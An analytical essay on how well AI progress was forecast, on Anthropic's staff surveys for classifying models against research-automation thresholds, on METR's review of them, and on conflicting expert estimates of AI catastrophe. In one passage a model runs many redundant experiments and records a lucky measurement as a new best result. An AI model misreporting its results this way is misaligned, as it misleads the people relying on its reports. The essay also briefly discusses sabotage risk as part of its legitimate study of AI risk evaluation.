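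Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts were:

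| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd, higher than most of the panel | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd, well above the panel's average | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
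| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(METR's task lengths in the third row are the times that the tasks take skilled people.)

The first row is surprising given the AI Digest survey, whose respondents correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of about 40% for the end of 2025. Todd joined the panel more than six months later, with more evidence, and still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Accurately forecasting one year's score evidently didn't mean that forecasters as a whole understood how fast scores would rise.

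Todd gives two reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. On a steady proportional trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect 10% to become 12%. Extending the trend beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the resulting forecast depends on which years the forecaster starts from and whether they add or multiply.

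Mathematics produced the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd was also badly wrong, having given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

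The panel's experts did somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, that earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if the experts spread that 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they gave only about a 4% chance that the breakthrough would come in the first year, as it did.

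The panel also disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Many of the experts behind a median of 60% would have acted very differently on their own forecasts than on the median.

### Company leaders

In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies come out best. Todd thinks someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The results are worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions. By August it had settled five, and four of them had failed. Three of the failures came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end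 of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The forecast of an olympiad gold by 2025 came true.

The website and Todd reach different verdicts partly because they score predictions differently. The website counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The website also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to fail than cautious ones. Todd's comparison is also biased, because it dates from a period of exceptionally fast progress, when anyone who had given high numbers was bound to look good. Neither gives leaders a Brier score, because most of them never stated probabilities.

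Still, experts were too quick to dismiss the leaders' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

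### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores often enough that anyone using such a forecast should consider an earlier date. But the record is less uniform than the last two years suggest. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes their forecasts, on the broadest tally, as "just right". A few years later, language models surprised most machine-learning researchers and superforecasters, according to an article that the journalist Kelsey Piper co-wrote. The 2016 survey alone would have given forecasters no reason to correct for underestimation.

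Forecasters have also overestimated other measures of progress. In an earlier tournament on Metaculus, participants underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Biology specialists expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did in 2025.

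Forecasters underestimated some of AI's economic effects. Both the AI Digest respondents and the superforecasters on the later panel set revenue too low, and most forecasters also set AI's share of work tasks too low. Customers can buy a better model as soon as it appears, so revenue can rise quickly as models improve, but broad effects on output and jobs require firms to reorganise. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

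A reviewer of dangerous capabilities therefore shouldn't apply the same correction to every survey answer. The forecasting record is a reason to expect a model to pass a written test earlier than virologists predict, but not a reason to raise their estimate of how many people the model would help to make a virus.

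## Staff surveys as evidence for classifying Anthropic's models

Anthropic's employees, unlike most of the experts in the previous sections, had a say in how a company classified its models. In February 2026 the company decided, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace a junior researcher. METR later obtained the questionnaire and concluded that the results were weak evidence about the risk, although it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

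### The entry-level researcher

If AI models could do AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster, and Anthropic worries that its methods for assessing and reducing risk might not keep up. Its safety policy therefore included a threshold called AI R&D-4 (for research and development). A model would reach it if it could "fully automate the work" of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Besides doing a junior researcher's short tasks, the model would have to pursue a project for weeks, investigate problems without supervision and work with colleagues.

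For any model above the threshold, Anthropic would have to maintain ASL-3 security, which it had already adopted for Claude Opus 4 because of biological risk. It would also have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own.

### When the tests stopped helping

Anthropic first relied on automated tests of tasks such as speeding up code, training a small model or writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. A model that failed most of them could hardly do a researcher's job, so a low score was good evidence that it fell short of the threshold. The job also involves vague goals and long projects, so a high score was much weaker evidence that a model had reached the threshold.

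That lasted about six months. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would rule out the threshold. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 in November and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 in February 2026. In another test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster using experimental software. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster.

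Anthropic said that its classification of Opus 4.5 drew partly on a staff survey, and that its classification of Opus 4.6 rested mainly on one because most of the automated tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Employees had tried the models on their own research, which no test fully reproduces, and Anthropic thought that asking them might be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of tasks.

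### Four surveys

The table lists the surveys for four models. "Drop-in replacement" means that the model could take over the job as it stands.

| Date | Model | Staff asked | Question | Answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 4 | Could it completely automate a junior researcher? | None said yes | Below threshold |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Same | None said yes; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Below threshold |
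| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Could it become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already; none above the threshold after follow-up, according to Anthropic | Below threshold |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Is it a drop-in replacement now, or could it be within three months? | 1 already; 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | Below a revised threshold |

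Anthropic changed the respondents as well as the question. For Opus 4.5, it recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its programming tool, Claude Code, the most. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people in general research and maintenance jobs. Anthropic saw drawbacks in both approaches, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, and lighter users may not know what a model can do.

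The change probably affected the results. Staff also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. The average estimate fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, although the newer model did better on most tests. The median was 100% both times, so a typical respondent reported getting twice as much done.

For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that it would conclude a model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below three times normal output. For Opus 4.6, when the survey mattered most, Anthropic set no such cut-off and said only that it would expect many staff to say yes if a model had reached the threshold. The Opus 4.6 answers would have easily met the old conditions, but without a rule set in advance, a company can decide what counts as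 reassuring after seeing the results.

### The five who gave other answers

Five of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 did not choose "unlikely". Three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after up to three months of work on the software around it, and two thought it already could. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these views. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it had barely raised their own productivity.

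Anthropic contacted all five. It said each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

It makes sense to go back to people who seem to have misread a question, but Anthropic didn't go back to the 11 who had answered "unlikely", and some of them may have misread it too. If two of the five worried respondents and two of the other 11 had ticked the wrong box, correcting all four answers would still leave five worried respondents, while correcting only the worried group's answers would leave three.

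The final count also depends heavily on the three-month limit. Anthropic wrote in the same document that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with powerful enough software around it. Those respondents could still answer "unlikely" if they expected that software to take more than three months to build.

Anthropic said the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. So Opus 4.6 got the written safety argument anyway, which reduced the harm a mistaken classification could do. But Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* also used the classification as the main reason to consider the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low.

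### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that argument. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished evidence. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical. It said it might have rated some critical if it had not had evidence from outside the company.

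One of its significant objections concerned the lowest answer staff could give, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 1%, so such answers cannot show that the risk is "very low".

METR also objected that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event, or at least not the only dangerous one. AI might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still decided what to study. AI progress could then speed up enormously even though no researcher had been fully replaced. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automated research in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

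METR rated the questionnaire's wording a minor issue. The questionnaire's title referred to ASL-4, and Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff who read this knew which answer the company expected.

The selective follow-up was another minor issue, because employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had access only to summaries. It also considered 16 responses too few to be strong evidence.

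One of the five people Anthropic contacted never gave a new answer to the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question and counted the reply as a no. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer directly.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had done poorly enough in METR's own tests, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Anthropic could not have known in February how those months of public use would turn out. Its conclusion was probably correct, but the survey had not established it.

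METR's independence was limited because the terms of the pilot allowed Anthropic to block publication of the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive details.

### What METR recommended

METR suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage. It wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model and what access they had. It also asked Anthropic to publish other signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power and how much it spends on research.

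METR based a second version of its review on two corrections it expected Anthropic to make to the *Risk Report*. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered. It would also describe the software improvements that staff had been told to imagine as "modest", as the questionnaire had. These corrections would make the report more accurate, but they would not make the survey more informative.

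Anthropic published the next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, less than two weeks after METR had sent it a first list of objections. The survey included only two more people than the previous one. This time Anthropic published worrying answers unchanged, without questioning the people who gave them, but it said it suspected that questioning them would have lowered the numbers.

### What "none of 16" can show

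Suppose Anthropic had drawn its 16 respondents at random from its technical staff, and that a share p of all such staff would say yes. The chance that none of the 16 says yes is (1 − p)¹⁶. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So even if the final count was right, up to about 17% of the staff might have said yes. The same formula gives the limits for the other surveys in which nobody said yes:

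| Survey | Number of answers | Highest share of all staff who might say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | 15% |
| Opus 4.6, as Anthropic counted | 16 | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, without the missing answer | 15 | 18% |

The survey on Opus 4 was too small even for Anthropic's own rule, since four noes can't show with 95% confidence that fewer than half of the staff would say yes. (It mattered little, because Opus 4 was well below the threshold on most of the automated tests.)

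Five of the 16 staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 (31%) at first gave a worrying answer, as did five of the 18 surveyed about Mythos Preview (28%). The 95% ranges for the whole staff are 11% to 59% for Opus 4.6 and 10% to 53% for Mythos Preview. The shares were practically the same, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking advance over Opus 4.6. The questions and samples differed a little, but it seems that surveys of this size can easily miss a large improvement.

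These calculations also make the surveys look more reliable than they are, because Anthropic did not pick its respondents at random and colleagues who discuss the same model don't give independent answers. More importantly, the 17% measures what staff believe. Even a survey of every employee, which would give the exact share, would not show whether they were right.

### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

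METR doubted that they would be, because of its own earlier experiment. From February to June 2025, it studied 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed they had been 20% faster with it, according to Dubach (2026), but they had actually taken 19% longer.

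METR (2026) reports an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so its size is unclear, but even the low end is far from what the developers believed. They knew the code well and had just done the work themselves. Outside specialists did no better, with economists forecasting a 39% saving in time and machine-learning experts a 38% saving.

One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, finds the result plausible for certain tasks and for the models of early 2025, but warns against generalizing further. The developer is also less confident now in their own sense that AI makes them faster. Anthropic's staff used much better models and had more practice with them, so their estimates may have been more accurate.

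The trial also doesn't show that the staff underestimated the danger. The developers in it overrated AI. If Anthropic's employees did the same, they would probably have been too ready to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague, and their "no" answers would be more reassuring than they look. But misjudging how much time a tool saves is different from misjudging what it could do after three months of improvements. METR especially doubted the second kind of judgement when it came from people who had spent little time with a model.

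METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI had started to save time, though neither group's result excludes a slowdown.

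METR considers the data very weak evidence because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed away. A growing number refused to do half of their work without it, and METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. The true time saving is therefore probably larger than the measured one. Some developers report very large gains, but METR can't use those reports in place of its measurements because its first trial showed how wrong such reports can be.

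The staff surveys can have the opposite bias. The trial lost enthusiasts, whereas Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.5 recruited mainly heavy users. Neither group is necessarily typical of all developers.

### The revised threshold

By the time Anthropic published its staff survey on Mythos Preview, the answers no longer corresponded to its threshold. Under the policy it had adopted in February 2026 and adjusted in April, a model met the threshold only if it could replace the whole research staff or speed up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling the pace.

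A separate part of the policy covers models with enough independence and access to sabotage important work. Anthropic believes several of its past models already fall into this category, and it wrote a separate risk assessment for Mythos Preview on that basis. It therefore no longer has to decide whether a model equals a junior researcher before it examines the risk of sabotage.

The change meant that Anthropic no longer had to make a decision for which it had run out of good evidence. It also made the research threshold much harder to reach, just as Anthropic expected its next models to cross the old one. But the second condition addresses one of METR's objections, because AI could double the pace of progress without fully replacing anyone.

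The survey was now only supporting evidence. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked informally with employees and watched how research was going. To the officer, the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgement.

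Anthropic supported the judgement with examples of the model's mistakes. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result. An outsider can learn more about what the model lacks from such examples than from the number of survey respondents who answered "no". But Anthropic found the examples by searching through complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails.

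### The pace of progress

To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic combined results from hundreds of tests into a single measure of ability and compared its recent rate of increase with the earlier rate. Up to Mythos Preview, ability had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point chosen for the recent period.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the change. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. It has given outside reviewers some details but can't publish them. The interviews also rely on staff to judge how much AI contributed to their own work. The developers in METR's study got this kind of judgement wrong, although they gave AI too much credit. Any help would have come from older models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to its own development.

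Anthropic also considered another staff survey, in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would not double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas on a large scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift staff reported, or about 40 times their productivity without AI.

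Anthropic did not publish the full calculation, but its two figures allow a rough estimate. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold increase in productivity doubles the pace, then a fourfold increase raises it by about 30%. Staff would have to underestimate their own gains by a factor of ten for this argument to fail. If Anthropic is right about how much progress depends on computing power, this is a much safer way to use a survey than counting yes and no answers.

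The old rule would have been harder to satisfy because it required a median productivity estimate below three times normal output. The average estimate for Mythos Preview was about four times, though this was a geometric mean, which is often close to the median but can differ from it. Mythos Preview might well have failed the old rule, even though most respondents thought it could not replace a junior colleague.

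Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had devised. As in the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic checked only the claims that pointed towards danger, but this time it acknowledged that doing so could bias the result.

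### The August risk report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The danger point is now "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by SiliconANGLE, and Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it.

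The wording of the threshold had changed again by then. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers the new version acceptable but harder to follow. The blogger expects AI companies to rewrite or sidestep a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but thinks a company would probably act on an obvious danger even if the model had not technically crossed the threshold.

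Anthropic now also tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. The test at least gives outsiders numbers to compare, which the Responsible Scaling Officer's impressions did not. But the scores need careful interpretation, because Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, yet it led Mythos 5 by more than 12 percentage points on the substitution test.

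## Expert panels that disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, so the best available test is to compare surveys. The results of two large surveys published in 2026 seem to differ widely. Experts in a Delphi study gave "dangerous capabilities", one of 24 risks, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about 72 times lower. Much of the gap probably comes from the surveys' different definitions of catastrophe.

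### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Participants chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

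For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The panel answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

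| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% range) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, they gave none a chance below 5%. The ranges show how much these averages might change with other respondents from the same pool, not how far they might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies".

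### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts on LEAP. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 came from industry and 68 were economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The survey's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within a five-year period. They also gave estimates assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which would leave AI as a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, which would produce AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' overall medians appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic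 Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also introduces a set of forecasts by AI models that put the chance by 2030 at 0.47%.

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold for 2050 and 2100, which is the figure the institute emphasises in its summary, and more than twelvefold for 2030. Two experts who agree completely about how dangerous advanced AI would be could therefore give very different answers for 2030 if they disagree about when it will arrive.

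### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, for example to democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a 20% chance that AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". That wording doesn't make clear that a purely financial loss also counted.

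LEAP's threshold for deaths is more than 800 times as high, and money doesn't count towards it at all. Luckily, the panel also answered a question with a much lower threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event did occur, the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. (This is only approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.)

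The same panel, in the same month, gave an answer about 50 times higher when the threshold was lower. This question used the same financial threshold as the Delphi study, and the panel's 16% is not far from the Delphi study's 21.5%. But this question set the death threshold at 50 rather than a million, and the Delphi experts could also count intangible harm. Still, the two panels may largely agree about a $100 billion disaster, even though their headline figures make their views of AI look opposite.

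Another difference is that the LEAP question concerns a single event, whereas the Delphi experts rated the harm from each risk over five years and may have added up many small losses. That would make $100 billion much easier to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the LEAP experts expect $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that rate, reported losses would total more than $100 billion within four years. AI would cause only part of these losses, but a Delphi expert could reasonably count a series of frauds as a catastrophe even if no LEAP expert would count it as a major event.

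Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for "catastrophic" harm at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. This left a gap between "severe", which stopped at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to pick one or the other. They concede that the types of harm may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian takeover, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

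### The form of the answer and the scenario

Asking experts to divide points among five boxes may push up their estimates. Someone with no idea what will happen might put 20 points in each box, which gives catastrophe a 20% chance, close to the highest averages in the study. A tendency to split points evenly can't fully explain the results, because the experts gave some risks less than 10%. But people are inclined to put something in a box labelled "catastrophic", and a respondent who thinks the true chance is one in a thousand has to leave it empty or enter a decimal. LEAP asked for the probability directly. No one has given both question formats to the same experts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

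The scenarios differ as well. Under business as usual, the Delphi experts had to assume that nobody would add safeguards. LEAP's overall question did not include this assumption, and some respondents wrote that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before 10% of humanity died. The Delphi study gives a rough measure of the effect of safeguards, since its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% under business as usual to 12% with pragmatic mitigations, a factor of 1.8. Saeri and colleagues described these mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

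### Means and medians

The Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. When most people give low answers and a few give very high ones, the mean is much higher than the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity within 100 years was 5%, but the mean was 14.4%.

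The Delphi experts probably had a similar spread of opinion, because Saeri and colleagues report that the panelists disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe. Anyone can calculate the medians from the public data.

When a panel splits into two camps of similar size, replacing a few members can greatly change its median. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If a panel had 51 sceptics and 49 worried specialists who gave these answers, its median would be 0.12%. Replacing two of the sceptics with worried specialists would raise the median to 20%, but the mean only from 9.9% to 10.3%.

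### Who volunteered

That collaboration also shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Both groups answered the same question, and their answers differed by a factor of about 170. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. The best one would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

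Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about risks in their own speciality. For example, a virologist who has spent ten years on pandemic preparedness will choose to rate weapons, and probably wouldn't have spent that long on it if they thought the danger was exaggerated.

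People who work on preventing human extinction give much higher estimates still. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in that field, 59 of them gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their estimates may be high because they know more about the danger than anyone else, or because few people would have entered the field if they thought the chance was one in a thousand, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell how much each explains.

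LEAP's organisers picked its members for their standing in several fields, which should reduce this problem. Some of it remains because experts could still decline to join, and more than a third of the panel works on AI policy.

### How much each difference could explain

The available evidence gives a rough size for some of these effects:

| Difference between the surveys | Evidence | Possible effect |
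|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophe | LEAP's answers for a large and a small threshold | Up to about 50-fold |
| Mean or median | AI researchers in 2023: 14.4% or 5% | About 3-fold |
| Scenario | Delphi answers with and without mitigations | About 1.8-fold |
| Who answered | Two opposed groups, same question | Up to about 170-fold |
| Form of the answer | None from these panels | Unknown |

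The first three effects together would more than explain the gap. Applied to LEAP's 0.3%, they would give about 80%, almost four times the Delphi figure. So at least one of them must be smaller here than the table suggests, or something else must have the opposite effect. The definition is most likely the main cause, because the evidence for it comes from LEAP's own experts. The effect of self-selection is the hardest to estimate, since the 170-fold gap is between two groups chosen because they disagreed.

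An experiment could settle most of this. An organiser would randomly give half of one panel the Delphi form and the other half the LEAP question, then swap the thresholds while keeping everything else the same. Until then, a reviewer who has to use one of these numbers should first check whether its definition of catastrophe matches the harm the classification is meant to prevent. Neither survey's definition matches the harm targeted by a rule about biological weapons that could kill thousands of people.

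### Eighteen risks at 10% each

The Delphi results can also be tested for consistency. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

With the actual figures for the five risks in the first table and 10% for the other 13, the combined probability rises to 91%. Probably few of the experts would say a catastrophe by 2030 is nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they never asked the experts for the combined probability and the risks are likely correlated.

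The risks also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the disaster would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues point out. Competitive dynamics (a race between AI developers) would do harm mostly by making other failures more likely. If two independent risks each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 36%. It falls to 30% if half of each risk consists of the same disasters (20% plus 20%, minus the 10% counted twice), and to 20% if the risks are entirely the same. If the 18 risks amounted to six independent ones, the chance of at least one would be 47% instead of 85%.

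However much the risks overlap, the total can't be lower than the largest single risk, because every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is also a catastrophe from AI. The Delphi figures therefore imply a total of at least 21.5%, and they are compatible with anything from there to 100%. (Different experts rated different risks, so even this lower limit is approximate for the panel as a whole.)

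The comparison with LEAP's lower threshold is therefore less reassuring. LEAP's estimate of roughly 16% by 2031 covers all AI-driven events, so the Delphi experts' total is at least 1.3 times as high and could be six times as high. That difference would still matter to an insurer or a government, but it is far smaller than the 72-fold gap between the headline estimates.

### Wording and anchoring

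The best evidence on how wording affects estimates comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the organisers gave random groups of AI researchers different versions of some questions. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group's median estimate was a 10% chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

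The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding may also exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

The surveys also ask about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that a milestone will have occurred by a given year, and the other half name the year by which it will have occurred with a given probability. The first group's answers tend to imply later dates. Neither version is obviously better, so the organisers combine the results.

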